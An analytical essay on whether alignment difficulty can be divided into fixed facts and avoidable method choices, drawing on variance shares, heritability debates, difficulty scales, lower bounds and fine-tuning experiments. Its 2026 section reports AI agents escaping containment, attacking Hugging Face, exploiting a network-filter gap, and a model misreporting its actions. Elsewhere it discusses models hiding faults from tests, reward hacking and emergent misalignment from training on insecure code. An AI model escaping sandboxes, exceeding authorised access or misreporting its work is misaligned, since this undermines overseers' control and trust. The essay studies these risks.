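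Tadepalli correctly interprets the indices as a guide to which data would resolve the most uncertainty, and warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input distributions were meant to span the published evidence. The paper's policy proposal is that governments could rule out an explosion, within the model, by slowing growth in efficiency until the first ratio is no higher than 1. This follows from the condition that both ratios must exceed 1, not from the 45%. If governments can slow efficiency growth, that growth is partly a matter of choice, so adding up the indices can't show how much of the outcome is fixed.

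Older models took their distributions from people's opinions. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates started from Carlsmith's argument, which divides an AI catastrophe into a series of steps. Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each step, then combined their answers at random 5,000 times and multiplied the probabilities. To find out which steps matter most, Bates compared the combinations with a risk below 3% to those with a risk above 35%. Answers about whether alignment is hard and whether people could contain a misaligned system differed between the two groups, but answers about whether there would be strong incentives to build AGI hardly did.

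Like a Sobol analysis, this analysis depends on how much the inputs vary. The respondents put the chance of strong incentives at 97% on average. The model multiplies probabilities to get the final one, so a catastrophe is impossible without these incentives. They seem unimportant only because almost everyone agreed about them. The amount of disagreement also depends on whom an analyst asks. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that AI researchers' estimates of existential risk had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, while language models' estimates had one of 4.6. The variance among researchers was therefore 25 times as large, though both groups answered the same question.

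Bates combined survey answers into possible worlds and concluded that we probably live in one where the risk is below 3%, since just over half of the combinations were that low. But Bates concedes that the result describes what people interested in AI believe. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* builds on the same argument by Carlsmith and fits distributions to the disagreement among expert reviewers of that argument. It tells users who enter a probability, "You are not estimating a value that exists out there in the world".

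It also shows what is wrong with Bates's conclusion. Adding uncertainty to Carlsmith's original inputs lowered the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changed the mean, which is what matters for a decision. If we instead describe survival as needing six things to go right, adding uncertainty raises the median risk, even though the world is equally dangerous under either description.

### Deciding what to study

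Even if these shares measure uncertainty, people can reasonably use them to decide what to study when the aim is to predict an outcome, research could determine an input's value, and the inputs cost about the same to study. The input with the highest first-order index is then the best one to investigate. Tadepalli has a good case for collecting better data on efficiency, because an explosion occurred in none of the combinations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. But the index assumes that researchers learn the exact value, so a study that only narrows the range would resolve less uncertainty.

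The Forecasting Research Institute applied similar reasoning without variance shares. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, forecasters sceptical of AI risk and others concerned about it worked together for eight weeks. They looked for "cruxes", near-term indicators they expected to change each group's estimate the most. The organisers asked about each group separately, which makes sense because evidence that would persuade a sceptic may be something a worried person already takes for granted.

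The method is less reliable if people are overconfident. A person who assigns 99% credence to harsh facts on weak evidence will calculate that studying the facts would resolve only 1% of their uncertainty, even though that credence is what they most need to check. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) warns that the usefulness of these indices depends on how well they hold up when the assumed distributions change. A companion paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018), alters the distributions to find where the indices differ most from the originals. In the two-by-two example, the facts' share ranges from 50% to 1% across the credences in the table, so a single figure would be a poor guide for a research funder unsure which credence to trust.

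Facts can also improve a decision even when they don't improve predictions on their own. In the example of interpretability and slowing down, the facts have a first-order index of zero, but the right method depends on them.

### Different credences, different shares

Suppose two researchers agree on all four numbers in the two-by-two example and both expect half of developers to be careful. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that the facts are harsh, and the second thinks there is a 90% chance. The first will then attribute 50% of the difficulty to fixed facts, and the second will attribute 12%.

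The researcher who expects harsher facts attributes a smaller share of the variance to the facts. Both researchers are equally sure which facts hold, so the facts contribute the same variance, 144, for both. But the choice of method matters much more under harsh facts, where being careful prevents 70 failures instead of 10. Methods therefore contribute a variance of 1,024 for the researcher who expects harsher facts and 64 for the other.

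These two could argue about whether the share is 50% or 12% without disagreeing about any response curve. They actually disagree about which row of the table is true, and they could say so directly by comparing 10% with 90%. Differences this large are realistic. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90% of AI researchers' estimates of existential risk ran from 0% to 70%.

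People can also report the same share while disagreeing about every curve. Suppose a third researcher gives 90% to harsh facts but thinks each number in the table should be half as large. Halving every outcome divides every part of the variance by four, so this researcher also reports a share of 12% but expects about 26 failures instead of 51.

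## When effort responds to how hard the problem looks

The two researchers who reported shares of 50% and 12% both expected half of developers to be careful, whichever row of the table is true. But if harsh facts produce warning signs, real developers who see them may take more care, and the method then depends on the facts. Biologists face the same complication when organisms with different genes end up in different environments. The variance formula has a covariance term for this, but biologists disagree about whether to count that term as genetic.

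### Red hair and basketball

Lewontin described how genes can affect income through discrimination. Genes affect how the body processes the amino acid tryptophan, and this affects how much pigment the skin contains. Employers discriminate by skin colour, and the people they turn away earn less. An analysis of variance would show only that economic success is heritable.

*Interpreting Heritability Causally* (Lynch and Bourrat, 2017) quotes a similar example, published in 1972 by the sociologist Christopher Jencks and colleagues, of a country that refuses to send red-haired children to school. Suppose that 10% of children have red hair, that children who go to school score 100 in reading and the rest score 60, and that nothing else affects the scores. The variance is 144, and all of it is associated with the genes for hair colour, so the heritability of reading is 100%. If the country opened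 its schools to everyone, every child would score 100 and the variance would be zero.

In both examples, other people react to a genetic difference. Organisms can also choose their surroundings, as when a heat-sensitive animal looks for a cooler habitat. Lynch and Bourrat imagine a gene that makes children like the musty smell of books. Children with it surround themselves with books, read more and do better on IQ tests.

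In 2001, William Dickens and James Flynn used basketball to show how much of a heritable skill can come from training. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, tall and athletic children have parents who play with them or schools that put them on a training programme. Identical twins who grow up apart may both get this training, because both are tall. In a twin study, their similar skill would then be attributed to their genes.

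A simple equation shows how small initial differences can grow. Suppose a player's final advantage is the starting advantage plus whatever extra training adds, and that better players attract more training, which adds three quarters of the final advantage:

final advantage = starting advantage + 0.75 × final advantage

The final advantage is therefore four times the starting one. A child who starts 2 points ahead ends up 8 points ahead, and 6 of those points come from training. A coaching programme that permanently gives another child 2 points would also end up adding 8, because the extra skill leads to more training in the same way. So skill can be highly heritable and still respond strongly to a change in the environment.

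### Does it count as genetic?

Most researchers attribute the low reading scores to the country rather than the hair genes. They disagree more about surroundings that people choose for themselves. The geneticists John Jinks and David Fulker thought such choices were "a more or less inevitable result of genotype", so they counted the effects as genetic. The philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin counted an effect as genetic only if the chain of causes stays inside the body. According to the encyclopedia, it is also wrong to credit genes for height with skill that came from training.

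Lynch and Bourrat object that the red-haired children and the book lovers have the same causal structure. In both cases a genetic difference changes the environment, which then changes the trait. They propose assigning the covariance to genes if genetic differences started it, and to the environment if environmental differences did.

Under this rule, the heritability of the gardener's plants depends on how variety and soil came to be matched, even though the plants would look the same either way. When 80% of the tall plants grew in rich soil and 80% of the short ones in poor soil, the varieties contributed 9 of the 20.2 units of variance, or 45%, and the covariance contributed another 7.2. If the gardener chose the soil to suit the variety, Lynch and Bourrat's formula adds the 7.2 to the genetic side, and heritability becomes 80%. If the soil came first, perhaps because people with rich plots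 could afford the tall seed, heritability stays at 45%.

Under Lynch and Bourrat's rule, if people bully red-haired children and this lowers the children's IQ, the bullying adds to the heritability of IQ. They accept this consequence and think it sounds wrong because people take "genetic" to mean that nobody is to blame or that nothing can be done. They cite an experiment in which people's views about what caused a car crash depended partly on whether the speeding driver was hurrying home to hide a present or a vial of cocaine.

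Lynch and Bourrat reject the objection that a cause should count as genetic only if no available change in the environment would alter the outcome. By that test the reading scores are environmental, because the country could open its schools. They reply that no accepted definition of a gene includes such a condition, and that phenylketonuria would fail the test too. Everyone calls that disease genetic, even though doctors can change its outcome by putting babies on a special diet. As with the reading scores, people are reacting to a genetic difference, because doctors prescribe the diet in response to the babies' genes.

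This is a good defence of their use of the word "genetic", but an education minister who wants to raise reading scores would still need to find out how opening the schools would affect them.

### The same four numbers with different pairings

For alignment, the question is what developers would do under each possible set of facts. Only one set is true, but developers also face many separate alignment problems, and some may be milder than others.

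In the two-by-two example, suppose that developers always use the careful method when the facts are harsh and the ordinary method when they are mild. Then 20 of every 100 attempts fail in both cases, so the facts seem not to matter. If developers do the reverse, 10 of every 100 attempts fail under mild facts and 90 under harsh ones. The next table covers these two extremes and some cases in between, with mild and harsh facts equally likely. A method "matches" the facts if it is careful under harsh facts or ordinary under mild ones.

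| Attempts in which the method matches the facts | Average failures, mild facts | Average failures, harsh facts | Variance that goes with the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 | No variance to divide |
| 90% | 19 | 27 | 7% |
| 50% | 15 | 55 | 39% |
| 10% | 11 | 83 | 85% |
| 0% | 10 | 90 | 100% |

The last column includes in the facts' share everything that follows from them, including how developers respond. The same calculation for methods gives the same percentages, so in the bottom row the facts and the methods each account for 100% of the variance. Lynch and Bourrat's approach would credit the facts rather than the methods if the facts led developers to choose the methods they did. But if a company neglected a problem because it was hard, the approach would attribute that neglect to nature, much as it attributes the closed schools to hair genes.

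We therefore can't work out the response curves from observed outcomes alone. A developer who has 20 failures on every problem may be in the situation shown in the top row of the table, or in a world where every combination of facts and methods gives 20. Dropping the careful method wouldn't change the number of failures in that world, but in the two-by-two example it would raise failures under harsh facts from 20 to 90. The developer's record is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether cutting back is safe.

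Comparing careful attempts with ordinary ones doesn't solve this. When effort matches difficulty in 90% of attempts, careful attempts average 19 failures and ordinary ones 27. The careful method seems to prevent only 8 failures, although it prevents 10 under mild facts and 70 under harsh ones. Medical researchers face the same problem when doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, because a good drug can then look useless.

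### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI made several decisions in 2026 that show it becoming more cautious after signs of difficulty. In July, the company revealed that its models had escaped a closed test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded testing and slowed work on the model until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI's written safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, ties effort to measured danger by requiring such safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical threshold.

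On 18 August, OpenAI said it would pause some training of its latest models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

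A month later, on 20 September, another agent got out during a training run. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools, until it had checked the repair and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

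On 28 September, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model fell short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other tested whether it reported what it had done.

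OpenAI has an interest in looking careful, but its account is more believable because pausing training and cancelling a launch are costly. Still, these decisions come from one company, and several concerned hacking ability and containment more than alignment. The signs also came partly from OpenAI's own methods. For example, the September escape depended on a gap in a filter that the company could have closed. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Kahn (2026) also reports that some of the extra effort, the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack, was not enough.

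Shelving a model also skews the evidence available to outsiders. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so a count of failures among released models would omit it and make alignment look easier than OpenAI found it to be.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since proposed a rule that depends less on warning signs. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). If the rule required the same level of care for every such run, effort would vary less with how hard a problem looked.

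### When hard problems get less care

Competition can instead make a company less careful when the problem is harder. Suppose a company fears its rivals and will accept a delay of up to six months for safety. The careful method takes three months under mild facts and two years under harsh ones, so the company will use it only if the facts are mild. That gives 10 failures under mild facts and 90 under harsh ones. The company may want safety just as much in both cases, but being careful takes longer when the problem is hard.

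OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is compatible with such a limit. The company tied the September pause to repairing one gap and testing the system further, so the pause doesn't show what it would do if a safe model needed two more years. Effort could rise with difficulty as long as the repairs are quick, then fall once they take much longer.

There is real pressure to keep going. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that after meeting the Chinese president in September, Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the leading developers and for government measures that "shift incentives". Such measures would be less necessary if each company's own interests already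 led it to slow down whenever a problem was hard.

Hidden failures can keep effort low even without competition, since developers can respond only to signs they see. Under harsh facts, models might behave well in tests for reasons that don't carry over to real use. If the tests look the same under both sets of facts, developers will use the ordinary method in both cases and have 20 failures under mild facts and 90 under harsh ones. If models are also better at hiding their faults under harsh facts, the tests may look more reassuring than under mild facts, and developers may take less care. GPT-6.1 Astra's poor score for reporting its own actions is worrying for this reason, although the tests did catch the problem.

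### What evidence would separate them

To find out whether effort follows difficulty, researchers need a measure of difficulty that the developer's response hasn't already changed. Outside evaluators could test each new model after the same standard training, before its developer does any extra safety work. They could then compare the results with the staff time and computing power the developer later puts into that work, and the delay it accepts. If effort keeps rising as the results get worse, developers are responding to difficulty. If effort falls when repairs would take a long time, and especially if companies cut pauses short when a rival is about to release a model, competition is the better explanation.

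Such tests could miss hidden failures, so evaluators would also need audits that don't depend on warning signs. They could pick models at random, including ones that had passed every test, and search all of them equally hard. They could also plant known faults in some models and count how many the developer's own tests find. If those tests miss many planted faults, and the audits find serious problems in models that had received little extra work, then the developer probably did little work on those models because it saw no warning signs. The records should cover abandoned training runs and shelved models as well as released ones.

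Even a complete record of effort may leave part of the response curves unknown. If developers always treat hard problems carefully, nobody will observe how the ordinary method performs under harsh facts. To find out, someone has to assign methods deliberately rather than choose them based on warning signs, in a setting where failures do little damage.

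## Is there a minimum difficulty that no method can remove?

Suppose experiments of that kind filled in every response curve. Developers could then divide the difficulty in a way that avoids most of the earlier objections. The minimum difficulty is the lowest cost that any allowed method achieves under the true facts. The avoidable difficulty is whatever the method in use costs beyond that:

f(N, M) = min f(N, m) + [f(N, M) − min f(N, m)]

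Here m runs over all the allowed methods. The two parts add up to the actual difficulty by construction. In the two-by-two example, if the facts are harsh, the ordinary method has 90 failures and the careful method has 20. The minimum is therefore 20, and the other 70 failures are avoidable. The fixed share is 20 ÷ 90, or about 22%.

The best way to save the share question is to ask how much of the difficulty would remain under the best allowed method. This question concerns a single world, so answering it requires no population of cases and no credences. The calculation still works when nature and method interact, because it compares two methods on the same response curve. It also doesn't require measuring the contributions of nature and developers in a common unit. The avoidable part is useful to know because it is what developers would gain by switching to the best allowed method.

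The number of failures is more useful than the percentage that is fixed. Under harsh facts, switching from the ordinary method to the careful one raises the fixed share from 22% to 100%, because no method can remove the 20 failures that remain. The share rises even though the facts are the same and the danger is smaller. Under mild facts, the ordinary method gives 20 failures and the minimum is 10, so the fixed share is 50%. That is more than twice the share under harsh facts with the same method, although the minimum is half as large.

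### Brooks's essential and accidental difficulty

Fred Brooks, a computer scientist, made a similar division for software in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He called a difficulty essential if it is inherent in software, and accidental if it comes only from how people currently produce software. Deciding what a program should do, designing its parts and testing the design are essential tasks, while translating the design into a programming language is an accidental one. High-level languages, which spare programmers from thinking about bits and registers, removed much accidental difficulty, and most observers credited them with raising productivity at least fivefold.

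Brooks asked whether any single development could raise productivity tenfold within a decade. If a fraction a of the effort is accidental and someone removes all of it, 1 − a is left, so the gain is

gain = 1 ÷ (1 − a)

Eliminating accidental work doubles productivity if that work is half of the total effort, and raises productivity fivefold if it is 80%. A tenfold gain requires 90%. Brooks doubted that accidental work still took up that much of programmers' time, so he expected no tenfold gain from eliminating it.

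The arithmetic is sound, and it would apply to alignment if someone knew what fraction of the effort better methods could remove. But Brooks's essential difficulty is not a minimum in the sense defined above, because he recommended several ways to reduce it, including buying software instead of building it and using quick prototypes to find out what users need. A firm that buys an accounting program avoids most of the work of designing one, although that work is inherent in accounting software. Brooks also doubted that artificial intelligence would bring tenfold gains, but he was considering the expert systems and speech recognition of the 1980s. Current AI models also help with design and testing, the tasks he called essential, so the human effort these tasks take can keep falling even if the tasks themselves are unavoidable.

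### Grading difficulty by what would suffice

Nobody can yet state the minimum for alignment in hours or failures, but we can ask which techniques would be enough. Sammy Martin expanded Olah's scale of effort this way in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Martin defines each level by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly.

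| Level | What would suffice | What this involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training | Systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate the system's behaviour in many situations |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | AI-generated feedback covers cases that human ratings miss |
| 4 | Scalable oversight | People use AI to supervise work they could not check unaided |
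| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | Aligned systems help to improve the oversight |
| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability | Overseers detect and penalise signs of deception inside the system |
| 7 | Experiments on potentially catastrophic systems | Systems defeat oversight, but researchers can still contain and study them |
| 8 | Theoretical research | Researchers must understand in advance how systems generalise, because experiments are useless or unsafe |
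| 9 | A new paradigm | Researchers must abandon deep learning, the basis of present AI |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

Each level describes a response curve by the point at which it falls low enough. In 2023, Martin placed the techniques then in use between levels 2 and 3. If alignment requires level 6 techniques, developers who stop at level 3 may make things worse, because their techniques could hide misbehaviour while making the system more useful and so more widely used.

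The levels can't be turned into shares. The scale is ordinal, so it ranks the levels without measuring the distance between them, and level 8 need not be twice as hard as level 4. Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. The scale also ranks techniques by how many problems they solve, not by how much work they take to develop. Martin thinks interpretability could be much easier to develop than scalable oversight, even though interpretability ranks higher.

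The required level also depends on what people want to build. Martin guessed that a more capable successor to GPT-4 might need level 5, while GPT-4 needed only level 2 or 3. "Aligned well enough" could mean that a technique keeps working however intelligent the system becomes, or that it works on a system just capable enough to reduce the overall risk, for example by doing alignment research. Given the same facts, the required level could be 10 under the first meaning and 5 under the second.

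### A formal lower bound

Anyone who puts alignment at level 10 needs a proof. A lower bound is a result showing that every method needs at least a certain amount of some resource. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University presented such bounds for alignment in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) and published a later version as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026).

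Nayebi treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives. Each objective assigns every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They have aligned on an objective when any two agents' expected values for it differ by no more than a tolerance ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

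The most general result is that for some objectives, states and starting beliefs, every possible way of communicating needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

M × N² × log(1/ε)

The logarithm is roughly the number of bits needed to state a value to within ε, and N² reflects the number of pairs of agents that have to agree. With base-2 logarithms and the unknown constant factor set to 1, the bound for 10 objectives, 5 agents and a tolerance of 1/1,024 is 10 × 25 × 10 = 2,500 bits. With 1,000 objectives it is 250,000 bits, about the size of a small image file.

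Such amounts are trivial. The bound becomes prohibitive only when the number of objectives is extremely large. If 100 yes-or-no features describe the world, it has about 10³⁰ possible states, and agents who needed a separate objective for each state could never finish communicating. Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode all human values with an acceptable amount of communication.

The theorem assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message without error. Nayebi argues that real agents can only do worse, which is right for any given set of objectives and beliefs. But the proof uses the hardest set, and real human values may be easier, because people share many beliefs and a single principle can cover a great many states. The theorem therefore doesn't show how difficult a typical problem would be for typical agents.

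The bound rises when the allowed methods are narrower. Nayebi considers agents who change their beliefs gradually with each bit they receive and who first establish shared beliefs by a particular procedure. For some problems, these agents need at least on the order of

M × N² × [Dν + log(1/ε)]

bits, where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart their starting beliefs are. With a million states and ν = 0.5, the bound in the small example goes from 2,500 bits to about 125 million. The agents still have only 10 objectives.

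Nayebi also proved an upper bound by describing a procedure that always reaches agreement. If δ is 0.1 and constant factors are again ignored, the procedure could take about 8 quadrillion two-bit messages in the same example. With no restriction on the method, the minimum communication needed for the hardest problems therefore lies between 2,500 and 16 quadrillion bits, so even in this simplified model it is known only to within a factor of several trillion.

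Nayebi calculates that two agents with limited computing power, a single objective and very loose tolerances could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe. This is an upper bound for one procedure, not a minimum, so a better procedure could need far fewer steps. Nayebi also gives a lower bound for agents who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. When those beliefs differ only about very rare states, the agents need an enormous number of samples to notice. Nayebi infers that in large environments some reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers want, is inevitable.

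Nayebi advises pursuing fewer objectives and concentrating testing on the situations that matter most for safety. On this view, alignment is tractable in principle if people make "wise menu choices". The number of objectives, M, is then partly a choice, and the minimum difficulty changes with it.

### Claims that alignment is impossible

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and argues that aligning AI through machine learning involves a logical contradiction. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list every rule the system should follow, yet Yao argues that they would need such a list to produce examples that teach the system to be safe. But learning is useful because a learner can generalise from an incomplete list. A spam filter, for example, catches messages that nobody described to it. It also makes mistakes, so the argument is a reason to doubt perfect safety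 but does not rule out a low rate of failure.

Yao supports the argument with five mathematical claims, some of which depend on very strict definitions of safety. One is that safe behaviours are a vanishing fraction of all possible behaviours. A system that receives two yes-or-no inputs and answers yes or no has four possible combinations of inputs, and there are 16 ways to assign answers to them. If only one assignment is safe, as Yao supposes, the fraction is 1 in 16, and it shrinks extremely fast as inputs are added. But if safety only requires answering no to one particular combination, 8 of the 16 assignments are safe. Neither fraction is the chance that training produces a safe system, because training does not pick behaviours at random.

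A neural network that stays well within the safe limits on every input it can receive will remain safe after a small enough change, so networks like it occupy some volume among all possible networks. This contradicts another claim, that safe networks occupy zero volume because a tiny change can always make a safe one unsafe. A tiny change can do that to a network at the very edge of safety.

Yao's claim about verification is stronger. One harmful response shows that a system is unsafe, but proving that no input produces one can take impossibly long. Yao proves that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. The proof concerns the hardest systems to check, and developers could try to build systems that are easier to verify. Similarly, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers routinely write programs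 that certainly do.

Yao replies that the worst case matters more for advanced AI, because a capable misaligned system will search for the rare situations in which safeguards fail. This is a good reason not to rely on average performance. At 1,000 decisions a second, even an error rate of one in a billion produces an error every 11.6 days on average. But this doesn't mean that developers must choose a kind of system that is hard to check. Yao acknowledges an alternative, listing new approaches that are "safe by construction" as one way forward.

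Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, surveys a wider set of impossibility results, including one showing that no monitor can always decide whether an action by a sufficiently complex system will cause harm. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that developers can achieve narrow objectives under restricted conditions, but concludes that nobody can guarantee alignment across every situation a system may meet. Großmann adds that human values change, partly under the influence of AI itself, so alignment needs continual work. In that case, the minimum difficulty would be an ongoing amount of work with no final total.

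These results mostly concern guarantees. A perfect guarantee could require infinite effort even if keeping failures below 4 in 100 took a manageable amount, so proofs about guarantees are little help in estimating the effort needed to reach a low failure rate.

### The textbook from the future

Yudkowsky is pessimistic about alignment, but he thinks it is possible. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he imagined getting a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work reliably. With it, he wrote, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares predict extinction, as MIRI does, but only if someone builds superintelligence with something like today's techniques.

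The two statements are compatible because one is about current techniques and the other is about the textbook's. Suppose current techniques fail in 99 of 100 attempts and the textbook's fail in 5. Then 94 of the 99 failures are avoidable, and the fixed share is about 5%. Someone who heard only the 5% figure would probably not guess that it came from a person who expects extinction.

The textbook is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence that the minimum is low. It also leaves out the work of discovering what the textbook contains. Using the ideas might take six months, but finding and then using them could take a century.

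### Which methods count

The minimum therefore depends on which methods an analyst allows. Suppose the facts are harsh, developers use the ordinary method, and the careful method takes two years. Suppose also that ten years of research would produce a technique that fails in only 5 of every 100 attempts.

| Allowed methods | Minimum failures | Avoidable failures | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that take up to six months | 90 | 0 | 100% |
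| Those that take up to two years | 20 | 70 | 22% |
| Those that take up to ten years | 5 | 85 | 6% |
| Those that take up to ten years, or not building the system | 0 | 90 | 0% |

A company that expects a rival to release a model in six months might use the first row, and a group of governments that could hold back every developer might use the third, though both would be describing the same facts. People also choose when to release models, so an analyst who takes the six-month deadline as given is treating a human decision as a fact of nature.

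The most awkward case is not building the system. This is a serious proposal, since MIRI wants people to stop developing AI until they have solved alignment. But if not building counts as a method, the minimum is always zero failures, and the measure can't distinguish easy alignment problems from hard ones. An analyst can exclude it by requiring the system to deliver certain benefits. The minimum then depends on which benefits are required, since a coding assistant may be much easier to align than a superintelligence.

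### A limit that turned out not to exist

Even when everyone agrees on which methods are allowed, they still have to find the minimum difficulty. A successful method shows only that the minimum is no higher than the difficulty that method achieved. Showing that no allowed method can do better requires a proof.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a problem has a minimum difficulty that no method in a defined class can remove. For example, the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers grows roughly as a power of n. Google DeepMind lowered the best known power to just under 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In November, OpenAI proved that 2.25 is optimal for arithmetic circuits, a precisely defined class of methods. Bill Gasarch writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he would have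 started to believe in 2.25 after about a month without an improvement, but that a proof had never occurred to him. Alignment has no comparable proof, and nobody has defined its possible methods precisely enough to attempt one.

People often infer an unproven limit from many failed attempts to beat it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, proposes a limit of this kind. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition lists values for three variables and is met if at least one of them has its listed value. The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis says that, for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles. If it is true, better algorithms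 could lower the exponent, but never below cn.

Researchers used this hypothesis and a stronger version of it to argue that many other problems were hard. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as the stronger version, but that computer scientists would "not likely disprove these assumptions in the near future". Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) contains notes Gasarch wrote around 2024. His first reason for believing in several similar limits was that many people had tried and failed to beat them. He called this "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting.

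OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm's exponent grows roughly as n × log log n ÷ √(log n), so the fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as the puzzles get larger. An internal Claude model found another refutation, which Anthropic published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Hardness results that depended on the hypothesis lost their support, although some of those problems may still be hard for other reasons.

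The evidence for that limit was better than any evidence for a minimum difficulty in alignment, because researchers had an exact definition of 3-SAT and had worked on it for decades. If a limit they widely assumed could be false, the lack of a known way to align superintelligence is weak evidence that none exists. Yao's argument about verification has a similar gap, because a coNP-complete problem lacks a fast general method only if P ≠ NP, which is unproved.

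However, the refutation has not made 3-SAT any easier in practice. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* shows that even the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm just tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle that large, since the observable universe contains fewer than 2^266 atoms. A limit that is false in principle can still hold for everything people will ever do, and a developer with a deadline cares about the practical limit. Similarly, a proof that alignment is possible might be little help if the method it described took longer than anyone had.

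### What people can establish

Developers can measure the gap between the method they use and the best one demonstrated so far. Under harsh facts, anyone with time to use the careful method can avoid at least 70 of the 90 failures. Nobody yet knows how to avoid the other 20, but calling them unavoidable would be a guess.

Only a lower bound can show that some of them are unavoidable. Suppose researchers proved that any method that takes at most ten years and produces a useful system must leave at least 3 failures. The minimum would then lie between 3 and 20, so between 70 and 87 of the 90 failures would be avoidable. A better method would lower the upper limit of 20, and a stronger proof would raise the lower limit of 3.

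## How facts and methods combine in trained models

Researchers can trace parts of a response curve in current AI models by changing one part of the training and keeping the rest the same. They can't change the fixed facts, but they can give different models the same training, or change what a model learned earlier, and see whether a method still has the same effect.

### The same code with a different reason

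In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on a narrow set of examples. The examples were programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. Nobody had asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The team called this emergent misalignment.

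*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 team's comparisons. In one, the team kept the insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

| Code in the training answers | Reason given in the requests | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | None | Almost none |
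| Insecure | None | About 20% |
| Insecure | A legitimate purpose | Almost none |

Training on insecure code causes substantial misalignment without the stated reason and hardly any with it, so the code and the reason interact. The table doesn't include secure code with a stated reason, but such training is unlikely to cause misalignment. The team's explanation was that giving flawed code to a teacher who wants it does not imply bad intentions.

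Including a reason in the training examples protects some models less than others. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the examples with a stated reason, it answered the usual test questions well, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions were part of a request about preparing class materials. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

The amount of insecure code also matters, more in some ranges than in others. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless conversations in different proportions. They then tested the models by telling them to format each answer as program text, which resembles the coding examples.

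| Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

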